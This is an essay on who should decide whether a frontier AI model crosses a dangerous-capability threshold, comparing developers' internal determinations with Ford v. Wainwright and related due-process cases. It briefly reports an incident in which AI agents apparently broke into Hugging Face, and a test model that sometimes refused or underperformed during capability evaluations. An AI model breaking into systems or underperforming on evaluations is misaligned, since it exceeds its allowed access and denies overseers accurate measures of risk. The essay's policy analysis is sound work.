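# Who should decide whether an AI model is too dangerous to release: Ford v. Wainwright and independent adjudication of capability thresholds

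## How developers decide today whether a model is too dangerous to release

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether their own frontier models are too dangerous to release, though outside testers take part and laws in California and the European Union now affect the process. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability, and its developer is the company that trains it. Before releasing or using a model, the developer usually tests it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could lead to harm on a very large scale, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human guidance. If the tests reveal such an ability, the developer should add protections or hold the model back.

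In Ford v. Wainwright (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected a Florida procedure in which the Governor alone decided whether a condemned prisoner was sane enough to execute. By analogy, if a state may not leave such a grave finding to one official, perhaps a society should not leave it to the company that built a model to decide whether that model is too dangerous to release. No court has applied Ford to AI, and the parts of the case most relevant to the comparison did not win a majority of the justices. Whether the analogy holds depends first on how developers make this decision today.

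### Thresholds and safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a specified level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or for not releasing the model at all. Safeguards are measures that keep the ability from doing harm, such as filters that block dangerous requests, access limited to vetted users, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers publish their thresholds, tests and safeguards in a policy called a safety framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

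Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use these weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic supposes there are hundreds of such specialists.

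Somebody has to judge from the evidence whether the help is "significant", or whether the model really replaces the specialist, because neither threshold is a test score. The determination is the finding that a given model has or has not crossed a threshold. The wording also varies between companies, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. As METR quotes the policies, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind asks whether it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".

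### One determination, from training run to system card

One example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, 2026. Anthropic published the results in its *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer reports a new model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic also put the same model on general release as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter filters.

Developers start testing a model before its training ends. Anthropic tests several snapshots, or copies saved at different points in training, and bases its final determination on both the version it plans to release and the trend across earlier snapshots. The tests range from cheap to very expensive. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches. A developer can compare the new model's general scores with those of an older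 model it has already judged safe. It can ask experts what usually stops an attacker, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and test whether the model removes that obstacle. Or it can have novices work through a harmless imitation of the whole attack, some with the model and some without, and compare the results.

All of this depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets the same score as one that does not know the answer. Anthropic therefore ran much of its weapons testing on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic judged that this had little effect on its conclusions. In October 2024 the company admitted, on a page it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026),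 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. It believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

The results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On a test of whether it could design DNA fragments that slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic no longer trusts that test much and plans to retire it. Human experts who tried the model rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert could offer). None of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median was 2,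 while two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it a 0.

In a planning exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Only some of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the others. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

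Given this evidence, Anthropic found it hard to be certain about CB-1, so it treated the model as having crossed that threshold, as it had with earlier models. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. This seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it is a judgment, because no number settled the question. The planning exercise is some evidence against the CB-2 conclusion, since generalists with the model nearly matched specialists, although matching a specialist in plant disease is well short of replacing one of the best weapons scientists in the world. Writing about the next model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) called such assessments "a function of vibes". He agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2, but complained that nobody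 outside the company could tell what result would have put it above.

Anthropic had made a similar admission about a different threshold, the one for AI that automates AI research. In February 2026 it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models as a group, and each system card explains how the new model changes that report's assessment. Under Anthropic's policy, in-house experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues comment on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. These comments are the closest the process comes to an opposing side, but the policy doesn't assign anyone to argue that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer,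 a staff member who runs the policy. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. The officer also approves decisions to release particular models.

Anthropic has some internal checks on those two people. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, get the report after the decision. Their approval is needed only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

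### Who has the last word

OpenAI separates advice from decision more formally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews one document on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards hold, then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Although this group examines the evidence most closely, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

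Much of what surrounds that chain changed in 2026. In May OpenAI published a separate document to show how it meets new legal requirements, but still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it dissolved the Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to a machine-written entry in an incident database, the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The incident was a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework was under revision. On November 17, OpenAI still sorted its tests by the framework's two central levels, High and Critical, in its *GPT-6.2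 System Card* (2026).

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To define them, it identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Version 3.0 of its framework, from 2025, leaves approval with governance bodies inside the company. All three companies therefore make the final decision internally. Two named officers make it at Anthropic, the leadership makes it at OpenAI with oversight from a board committee, and corporate bodies make it at Google DeepMind.

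Anthropic made the largest change, which affects what happens after a determination. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised since 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Its current policy sets out what the whole industry should do at each threshold and, separately, what Anthropic plans to do on its own. The company says there that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

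Anthropic still promises that if it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer.

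Although the same policy gives two officers the final say, Anthropic writes in it that the best way to carry out the industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and determine which of their safety arguments are adequate. The company does not claim that its present arrangement is the right one in the long run.

### Writing the threshold, finding the fact, choosing the response

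Debates about release tend to conflate three questions: who sets the threshold, who determines whether a model has crossed it, and who decides what happens next. OpenAI answered all three for its model Astra. It wrote the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which its framework reserves for abilities that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In August 2026, it reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet that threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet it because, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also chose the response, which was to prepare the model for release with stronger safeguards.

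Different bodies can answer the three questions. A legislature could write the threshold and let the company determine whether its model crosses it, or an outside body could make that finding and let the company choose its safeguards. The comparison with Ford applies to the finding, because the Florida dispute was over who decides whether a prisoner is sane, and how. It is much less useful for deciding how dangerous is too dangerous, or what a country should do about a model once everyone agrees what it can do.

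Keeping the finding separate matters because people can agree about the risk and still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. In November 2026 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz objected to the matching finding for Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is narrower. It requires the pace of progress itself to double, plausibly in large part because of automation. In July the company had revised the text to make clear that a steady overall pace would not count, even if that pace would have been far slower without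 AI. Anthropic gave reasons for the revision, and they may be good, but it was both writing and applying the threshold, and it revised the text while its models were getting close.

Other protections also depend on this finding. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has found to cross the automated-research threshold. Its promise to delay when it is in the lead also requires that finding. If Anthropic wrongly finds that a model has not crossed the threshold, these protections won't apply either, unless the Trust asks for a review.

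### Two ways to be wrong

When elicitation is weak, testers see less than the model can do, so a developer is more likely to find that a dangerous model is below the threshold (a false clearance). A developer that treats every doubtful case as a crossing, as Anthropic does with CB-1, is more likely to find that a harmless model is above the threshold (a false alarm).

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the finding triggers. For CB-1, the safeguards were already in place from earlier models, so a cautious finding placed little extra burden on Anthropic. The company says that in such cases it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed the threshold. A false alarm does more harm when it leads to new filters, a delay or no release. The developer loses sales and falls behind competitors. Filters can also hurt users. The cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 still block some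 legitimate work, and the same filters on a harmless model would block that work without making anyone safer.

A false clearance mostly harms people other than the developer. It may also go unnoticed for years, since a model can be able to help with a weapon long before anyone with the will and the means asks it to. A false alarm hurts the developer at once, while it may never learn of a false clearance, so it has a reason to lean towards clearing its models even if everyone involved is honest. Developers can resist this incentive, as OpenAI did in the case of Astra, when it found against its own model. But that finding required stronger safeguards and still left OpenAI a way to release the model, so it was an easier test than a finding that would have kept the model off the market altogether.

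## What Ford v. Wainwright decided about who may find the deciding fact

The Governor of Florida had to judge the sanity of a prisoner named Alvin Ford. In *Ford v. Wainwright* (1986), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that the Constitution forbids executing an insane prisoner. Seven objected to the way Florida had decided that Ford was sane, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it. Any argument based on the case has to start with what happened to Ford and an exact count of the votes.

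### Ford's illness and the Governor's decision

A Florida court convicted Ford of murder in 1974 and sentenced him to death. Nobody suggested he was incompetent at the time of the crime or the trial. His behaviour began to change in early 1982. After reading about a Ku Klux Klan rally in nearby Jacksonville, he came to believe that the Klan and others were conspiring to drive him to suicide. He thought the guards were killing people and hiding the bodies in the concrete enclosures used for beds. Later he said that 135 friends and relatives were hostages in the prison, and by "day 287" of the crisis he had added several senators to the hostages. He called himself Pope John Paul III and said he had appointed nine new justices to the Florida Supreme Court.

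Ford's lawyers turned to two psychiatrists. Jamal Amin evaluated Ford over about 14 months, using taped conversations, letters, medical records and interviews with people who knew him, and in 1983 diagnosed a severe illness closely resembling paranoid schizophrenia. Ford then refused to see Amin again, believing he had joined the conspiracy. Harold Kaufman interviewed Ford that November. Ford told him the state could not execute him because he had won a landmark case. Kaufman concluded that Ford saw no link between the murder and the death penalty, and sincerely believed he owned the prisons and could control the Governor through mind waves. Kaufman saw no reasonable possibility that Ford was faking. A month later Ford was speaking to his lawyers in a code built around the word "one".

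Florida law already barred the execution of prisoners who could not understand the nature of the death penalty or why the state had imposed it. When the Governor learned that a condemned prisoner might be insane, he had to halt the execution and appoint three psychiatrists to examine the prisoner together. After reading their findings, he either signed a death warrant or sent the prisoner to a mental hospital. This process took place entirely inside the executive branch, and Florida offered no other way to decide the question.

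The three psychiatrists saw Ford once, for about 30 minutes, with eight other people present, including his lawyers, the state's lawyers and prison officials. The Governor had ordered the lawyers not to take part "in any adversarial manner", in line with his publicly announced policy of excluding all advocacy on the prisoner's behalf. Each psychiatrist wrote a report of two or three pages. One diagnosed psychosis with paranoia, another called Ford psychotic, and the third found a severe "adaptational disorder" that seemed to him "contrived and recently learned". All three concluded that Ford understood the penalty he faced.

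Ford's lawyers tried to send the Governor other material, including the reports from Amin and Kaufman. His office refused to say whether he would consider it. On April 30, 1984, the Governor signed a death warrant without explanation. The state courts denied Ford a hearing on his sanity. His lawyers then sought habeas corpus, a procedure in which a prisoner asks a court to rule that the government is holding or punishing him unlawfully. A federal district court turned them down without a hearing, a divided appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court took the case.

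### How the nine justices voted

Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote the main opinion. Its first two parts hold that the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, forbids states from executing a prisoner who is insane. English common law had barred the practice for centuries, and no American state permitted it in 1986. Marshall reasoned that executing someone who cannot understand why he is dying has doubtful value as retribution, sets no example to others and "simply offends humanity". Justices Brennan, Blackmun, Stevens and Powell joined these two parts, giving them five votes.

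The rest of Marshall's opinion explains what was wrong with Florida's procedure. Powell did not join that part and gave his own reasons for ruling against Florida. Marshall's part therefore had only four of nine votes, which makes it a plurality opinion, the one with the most support among the justices on the winning side but not a majority of the court. Justice O'Connor, joined by Justice White, denied that the Constitution itself protects insane prisoners from execution but still found the procedure unlawful. Justice Rehnquist and Chief Justice Burger would have upheld the procedure.

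| Justices | Does the Eighth Amendment forbid executing the insane? | Was Florida's procedure adequate? | Could the Governor make the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall, Brennan, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No, because he was not neutral |
| Powell | Yes | No | Federal courts owed his finding no deference, and the state should provide an impartial officer or board |
| O'Connor, White | No, but Florida's own law gave prisoners a protected interest | No | Apparently yes, if he considered the prisoner's written submissions |
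| Rehnquist, Burger | No | Yes | Yes |

In *Capital Punishment and the Incompetent*, the lawyers Enzinna and Gill (1989) concluded that seven justices agreed that the prisoner must have some opportunity to be heard. They found little other concrete guidance for the states, and they quoted a federal court that had called the case "a precedential quagmire". They also wrote that the Supreme Court had "held" that a state may not leave the decision wholly to its executive branch. That overstates the result, since the passage they cited comes from the part of Marshall's opinion that had only four votes.

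### Marshall's three objections

Marshall began from the need for accuracy. He argued that because an execution cannot be undone, a state that may carry one out only if a certain fact is true must find that fact with great care. Accuracy mattered even more in Ford's case because psychiatrists could offer only what an earlier justice had called "a hazardous guess", and because the outcome depended on that finding alone.

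Marshall's first objection was that Florida had excluded the prisoner from the process. The year before, the court had recognised that psychiatrists often disagree about diagnoses, so whoever decides a defendant's sanity at trial needs the evidence of both sides. Marshall thought the same applied after conviction. The Governor had heard only from people who had spent half an hour with Ford, while the psychiatrists he may have ignored had studied Ford in much more depth. Leaving out their evidence made an error much more likely.

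Marshall also objected that nobody could challenge the state's psychiatrists. Cross-examination, "or perhaps a less formal equivalent", could have revealed what each opinion was based on, how confident the psychiatrist was, whether he had made mistakes before, whether his views on capital punishment had influenced him, and what he meant by ambiguous words. Without it, Marshall thought, a decision-maker cannot be expected to choose sensibly between experts who disagree. In this case, one of the Governor's psychiatrists suspected that Ford's disorder was contrived, while Kaufman had firmly ruled that out. In a footnote, Marshall also criticized the examination itself, because a single group interview did not let the psychiatrists decide that they needed more time or different methods.

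Justice Marshall called the Governor's role "perhaps the most striking defect" in Florida's procedure. The Governor chose the experts and made the final decision, though his own subordinates had been responsible for every stage of Ford's prosecution, from arrest to sentencing. Marshall thought "the commander of the State's corps of prosecutors" lacked the neutrality that reliable fact-finding requires. He knew of no other situation in which the law left a constitutional right to an administrative body whose decision no court could review. Like the general rule against biased judges, his objection concerned the decision-maker's position, and he did not accuse this particular Governor of bad faith.

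Marshall said that a state need not hold a full trial, and that it might require strong initial evidence of insanity to limit baseless or repeated claims. He pointed to Florida's existing procedures for deciding whether defendants were fit to stand trial and whether to commit people to mental hospitals as possible models. But he insisted that both sides should be as free as possible to present evidence, and he wanted states to select and use experts in ways that encourage neutral, professional judgment. Ford was to get a new hearing before a federal district court.

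### Powell's minimum procedure

Powell's opinion later became more important than Marshall's on these questions, although he wrote only for himself. He gave two separate reasons for disregarding the Governor's finding. One came from the habeas corpus statute, which required federal courts to presume that the factual findings of a "State court" were correct. Powell wrote that the term could not be stretched to include the Governor, because a court must be independent of the prosecution. He added in a footnote that an independent panel of psychiatrists, who would both examine the prisoner and decide whether he was sane, might well qualify as a court.

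Powell therefore cared more about independence from the prosecutors than about whether the person deciding was a judge. But this part of his reasoning concerned how much weight a federal court must give a state's finding, so it did not establish that a Governor may never make one.

Powell's other reason was constitutional. The Due Process Clause requires a state to use fair procedures before it takes away a person's life, liberty or property. He thought Florida had broken that rule by relying solely on psychiatrists it had appointed. Ford could neither offer contrary medical evidence nor explain what was wrong with the state's examinations, and Powell wrote that this invited "arbitrariness and error".

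Powell then wrote that the state should appoint "an impartial officer or board" to hear arguments and evidence from the prisoner's lawyer, including psychiatric opinions that contradict those of the state's experts. Beyond these basic requirements, he thought states should have substantial freedom to design the process, which could be "far less formal than a trial".

Powell had three reasons for asking so little. First, the state had already established its right to execute Ford and could still do so if he recovered, so the dispute was about when the execution could take place. Second, Ford's competence at trial must have been established, or clear enough that nobody seriously questioned it. The state could therefore presume that he was still sane and require "a substantial threshold showing of insanity" before giving him a hearing. Third, Powell considered sanity a subjective judgment in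 a difficult field, and thought that live testimony, cross-examination and oral argument were "not necessarily the best means" of reaching sound and consistent conclusions about it. He cited an earlier decision on commitment to mental hospitals, in which the court had suspected that the protection of adversarial hearings might be largely an illusion.

Marshall and Powell agreed that psychiatry was uncertain. Marshall thought this meant experts needed more questioning, while Powell doubted that a contest between lawyers would bring anyone closer to the truth. Neither justice had data on which method produces fewer errors. Cross-examination adds most when an expert's weaknesses don't show in a written report. In Ford's case the two approaches would have differed little in practice, because under Powell's minimum Amin and Kaufman could have criticised the state's three reports in writing, and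 an impartial decision-maker would have had to consider their criticisms.

Enzinna and Gill challenged Powell's suggestion that psychiatrists might decide these cases themselves. They separated establishing the prisoner's mental state from judging whether it meets the legal standard. They wanted a judge or jury to make that judgment because they considered it partly moral, since it depends on whether the prisoner understands enough to justify executing him. They also feared that the available psychiatrists might lean towards execution, since many who oppose the death penalty refuse to take part in such cases, and that state-appointed psychiatrists might assume they work for the state.

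Enzinna and Gill's best evidence comes from one of the Governor's experts, who had noted that Ford could manage daily life, got on with guards and other prisoners, and seemed to understand what was happening around him. They pointed out that a person with delusions can often do all of this while believing, as Ford did, that he will never be executed. The psychiatrist seems to have answered an easier question than the one he was legally required to answer. A lawyer might have exposed this with a single question, and a written reply from Kaufman might have done the same if someone had read it.

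### The case for leaving the decision with the Governor

O'Connor found much less wrong with Florida's system. She relied on the state's own statute, under which the Governor "shall" send a prisoner to a mental hospital if he lacks the required understanding. Because that wording was mandatory, prisoners could expect the state to follow it, and the Due Process Clause protected this expectation. But she thought the Clause required very little here, because the state had already convicted Ford lawfully, prisoners had an obvious motive to make false claims, and a prisoner whose claim had failed could always say that he had gone insane since. She would have required the decision-maker to consider the prisoner's written submissions, but not always to allow oral argument or cross-examination. She found only "one aspect" of the procedure unconstitutional, the refusal to hear Ford's side, and would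 have sent the case back to Florida to try again.

Rehnquist relied mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Solesbee v. Balkcom* (1950). A condemned prisoner in Georgia had claimed to be insane, and the Governor had appointed three physicians, who declared him sane. Georgia law provided for neither an adversarial hearing nor review by a court. The justices upheld this procedure by seven votes to one. Justice Black, writing for the majority, compared postponing an execution for insanity to a reprieve, an act of mercy that governors had traditionally controlled. He acknowledged that governors and physicians could make mistakes, but said that judges could too. He warned that if every claim of insanity led to a court case, a prisoner could delay his execution for as long as he kept inventing new claims. Black also supposed that most governors would welcome any information about a decision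 on which a life depended, though Florida's Governor later adopted the opposite policy.

In 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court followed *Solesbee* in *Caritativo v. California*. In California, the prison warden decided whether to begin a sanity inquiry, and if he did not, only the Governor could suspend the execution.

Justice Frankfurter, who dissented alone in *Solesbee*, argued that the procedure owed to a prisoner depended on whether the Constitution forbids executing the insane. He reasoned that the state could decide who is insane in any way it liked if sparing them was only an act of mercy, but had to give the prisoner a fair chance to show his insanity if the Constitution forbade the execution. The majority in 1950 had set that question aside. In 1986 five justices held in *Ford* that the Constitution does forbid it, which removed much of the basis for *Solesbee*.

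Frankfurter did not question the good faith of governors, but he wrote that a conclusion is not reliable just because it was "reached in good conscience". Of the 48 states at the time, he found only six, including Georgia, where the inquiry could clearly take place behind closed doors with nothing submitted on the prisoner's behalf. He was still willing to leave the decision to "a Governor, a board or a judge", as long as the prisoner could put his case. Marshall quoted Frankfurter twice on the need for a fair hearing, but his objection to the Governor went beyond what Frankfurter had asked for.

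Rehnquist also argued from history that the executive judged whether a condemned prisoner was sane at common law, so Marshall could not claim to follow tradition while taking that decision away from the executive. Marshall replied that the law had required delaying an insane prisoner's execution and had not left the delay to anyone's mercy. Both justices cited Walker's *Crime and Insanity in England*, and both may have been right, since the law can require a delay and still let an officer of the Crown decide who qualifies. Marshall's better answer, elsewhere in his opinion, was that modern law governs how courts protect a right, however old the right is.

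Rehnquist's evidence on modern practice was weaker. He listed 17 state statutes that gave a role to the executive or to the prisoner's jailers, but he combined those that let an official start an inquiry with those that let an official decide it. Enzinna and Gill counted only four states that left the decision to the executive before 1986, against 24 that used a judge or jury and nine that used mental health professionals. They also had some evidence against the fear of endless false claims, which covered one state over a short period but was more than the other side offered. While Ford's appeal was pending and his case was well known, fewer than five per cent of the prisoners on Florida's death row claimed to be insane.

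### What Florida, Texas and Alabama had to change

Florida changed its system surprisingly little. According to Enzinna and Gill, the state's supreme court let the Governor keep his procedure for making the first finding, but that finding was no longer final because a prisoner could ask a judge to review it. The judge had to read the experts' reports and any written submissions from the two sides, but did not have to hear witnesses.

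In *Panetti v. Quarterman* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court clarified which opinion in *Ford* controls. Scott Panetti had killed his wife's parents in Texas in 1992, after years of serious mental illness. His experts said he knew Texas claimed to be executing him for murder but believed the state really wanted to stop him from preaching. In February 2004, after a federal court had put his execution on hold, he filed ten motions in a state court, including requests for a hearing and for money to hire an expert. The judge said he would rule on most of them after two court-appointed experts reported. They found Panetti competent and accused him of deliberately manipulating the interview. His lawyer objected and asked again for a hearing and an expert. The judge closed the case based on the experts' report, without ruling on the motions.

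Five justices found this procedure unconstitutional. Justice Kennedy said that when no opinion has a majority, the narrower holding controls, so Powell's opinion in *Ford* sets the minimum that states must provide. Once a prisoner has made a substantial threshold showing, he is entitled to a fair hearing and an adequate chance to answer the court's experts with his own evidence. Panetti never had that chance. The state court had also refused to keep a transcript, given his lawyer inaccurate information, and told the prosecution about a change of plan without telling him. Kennedy left open whether a prisoner might ever have a right to cross-examine witnesses, so Marshall's objection on that point has not become law. Four justices dissented, and SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Thomas thought Texas had "more than satisfied" Powell's requirements. Such sharp disagreement about the same record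 suggests that Powell's standard does not settle very much.

The decision-maker in *Panetti* was a Texas judge who did not command the prosecutors, but his finding still failed because he had not properly heard the prisoner. Independence is therefore not enough without a real chance to respond. The case did not test whether an interested official who listens carefully to both sides would be acceptable. Kennedy did not mention Powell's "impartial officer or board" when he summarised the basic requirements, probably because nobody was disputing the judge's impartiality. Since Kennedy treated Powell's opinion as the constitutional minimum, the better reading is that the minimum includes impartiality. But that reading rests on a sentence in which Powell gave his "view" of what was required "in general", and the result in *Panetti* did not depend on it.

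The justices also corrected the lower courts' test. A federal appeals court had considered it enough that Panetti was aware of the state's reason for executing him. Kennedy held that awareness of the reason "is not the same as a rational understanding of it". Panetti could repeat the state's explanation accurately even though his delusions made it meaningless to him. Even a fair hearing would not have protected him under the old test, because the district court that heard his experts had felt bound to treat his delusions as irrelevant.

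The U.S. Supreme Court refined the test further in *Madison v. Alabama* (2019). Vernon Madison, who killed a police officer in 1985, developed dementia after several strokes and said he could no longer remember the crime. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that forgetting a crime does not by itself prevent an execution. Dementia can prevent one, as can delusions or any other mental disorder, if it leaves the prisoner unable to understand rationally why the state wants to execute him.

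Kagan then considered whether the Alabama court had understood this. Its latest ruling explained in a single sentence that Madison had not made a substantial threshold showing of "insanity". Alabama had repeatedly argued that only prisoners with delusions could qualify. The majority could not tell whether the state court had accepted this mistaken argument, so it sent the case back for a new decision. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that nothing in the record showed that the state court had made this mistake, and that Madison's lawyers had changed their argument after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

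*Madison* illustrates why a conclusion without reasons is hard to review, though it does not create a general duty to give reasons. In *Ford*, Florida's Governor had given none. Marshall mentioned this in his account of the facts but did not include it among his three objections.

### What a fairer procedure changed

In 1989, after the Supreme Court had sent Ford's case back, a federal judge found him competent to be executed. Ford's lawyers appealed, but he died of a respiratory illness in February 1991, before the appeals court ruled. A fairer procedure may therefore not change the result, though the 1989 finding doesn't prove that the Governor had been right, because five years had passed and a prisoner's mental state can change. In Panetti's case, by contrast, a judge ruled in 2023 that he was not competent to be executed, and he died on death row two years later. But by then the legal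 test had changed as well as the procedure, so we can't tell from his case which change made the difference.

We can learn little from these outcomes about how often each kind of procedure gets the answer wrong. The justices in *Ford* argued from how the procedures worked, and none of their opinions compared error rates. A Governor who refuses to read one side's evidence will miss any mistakes it would have revealed, and nobody outside his office can find out how many there were. This is a good reason to expect more errors, but we can't tell from it how many more.

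### The narrowest and the broadest rule

When the law forbids a state to execute an insane prisoner, and a prisoner makes a substantial showing that he is insane, whoever decides whether he is insane must first consider his evidence and arguments. This is the narrowest rule, and seven justices supported it. It also fits everything the court decided in *Panetti*.

An argument about AI developers needs a rule much closer to the broadest one. Under that rule, when a grave and irreversible act is permissible only if a disputed fact is true, nobody with a stake in the act should have the final say on that fact, and the people a mistake would harm must be able to present evidence and challenge the experts. The rule rests on Marshall's four-justice plurality, with partial support from Powell, and no court has applied it to AI.

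## The rule against judging one's own cause and its exceptions

Marshall's objection to the Governor won only four votes in *Ford*, but it drew on a much older rule that majorities have applied in many other cases. The rule, known by the Latin maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua*, is that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. In its narrowest form, it bars judges from hearing cases to which they are parties. Courts have since extended it to judges who would gain from a particular result, and sometimes to officials who are not judges.

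*Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) traces the maxim to the Roman law code of the emperor Justinian. The leading English precedent is *Bonham's Case* (1610), in which a college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison doctors who practised without a licence. Chief Justice Coke objected that this made the college's officers "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. The college apparently also kept part of the fines.

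Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons for the rule in *Leviathan* (1651). The first is that we should presume that people act for their own benefit, so someone who judges his own dispute is likely to get it wrong. The second is that if one side may be the judge, the other has an equal claim to the role, so judging one's own dispute is unfair to the other side even when the judge is impartial and the verdict is correct.

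The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to an executive official in *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995). The Attorney General had certified that a federal employee was doing his job when he allegedly injured someone, which would have protected the employee from the lawsuit. The parties disputed whether a court could review that certificate. Like Florida's Governor, the Attorney General was finding a fact on which someone else's rights depended. Vermeule considers the Court's use of the rule strained, since the Attorney General was at most favouring other federal employees.

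The Due Process Clause binds governments, not private companies, so the cases on biased judges apply to AI developers only by analogy. They are still useful because they distinguish several kinds of interest that people tend to call "bias".

### Four interests that can disqualify a decision-maker

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction because the mayor who tried the case had "a direct, personal, substantial pecuniary interest" in reaching it. He was mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, but the state's Prohibition law let him try alcohol cases from all of Hamilton County, which had more than half a million residents. He convicted Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and ordered him to stay in jail until he paid. The mayor also collected $12 in costs, which he would have lost by acquitting Tumey. In less than eight months of 1923,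 liquor cases earned him $696.35 on top of his salary.

Ohio argued that Tumey was clearly guilty and had received the minimum fine. Chief Justice Taft replied that Tumey was entitled to an impartial judge no matter how strong the evidence was.

Taft had another reason for reversing. The village had received more than $7,000 from liquor fines over the same months, and the mayor was responsible for its finances. When a majority of the voters petitioned against the liquor court, he answered that he would keep it going if the village needed the money.

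In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a mayor's interest in his village's revenue was enough by itself to disqualify him as a judge. The mayor of Monroeville, Ohio, took no share of the fines he imposed, including two of $50 on Ward for traffic offences. But his court supplied between 37 and 51 per cent of the village's income each year from 1964 to 1968. When state legislation threatened this income, the village hired management consultants to study the loss. The police chief routinely charged people under village rules where he could, which sent the fines to the village instead of the county. Seven justices held that the mayor was disqualified because his responsibility for the budget might make him want to keep revenue from fines high.

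An official's link to an institution's money can also be too weak to require disqualification. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by the mayor of Xenia because his connection to the city's finances was too remote for the court to presume bias. He earned the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted, and he was only one of five commissioners who governed the city alongside a city manager.

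A decision-maker can also have a non-financial interest, such as defending his own past work. As district attorney of Philadelphia, Ronald Castille approved seeking the death penalty against Terrance Williams, who was convicted of a 1984 murder. Decades later, Castille was chief justice of Pennsylvania when the state's highest court considered Williams's claims of prosecutorial misconduct. According to Justia's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), Castille refused to step aside and did not explain why. He joined a ruling that restored the death sentence and retired two weeks later.

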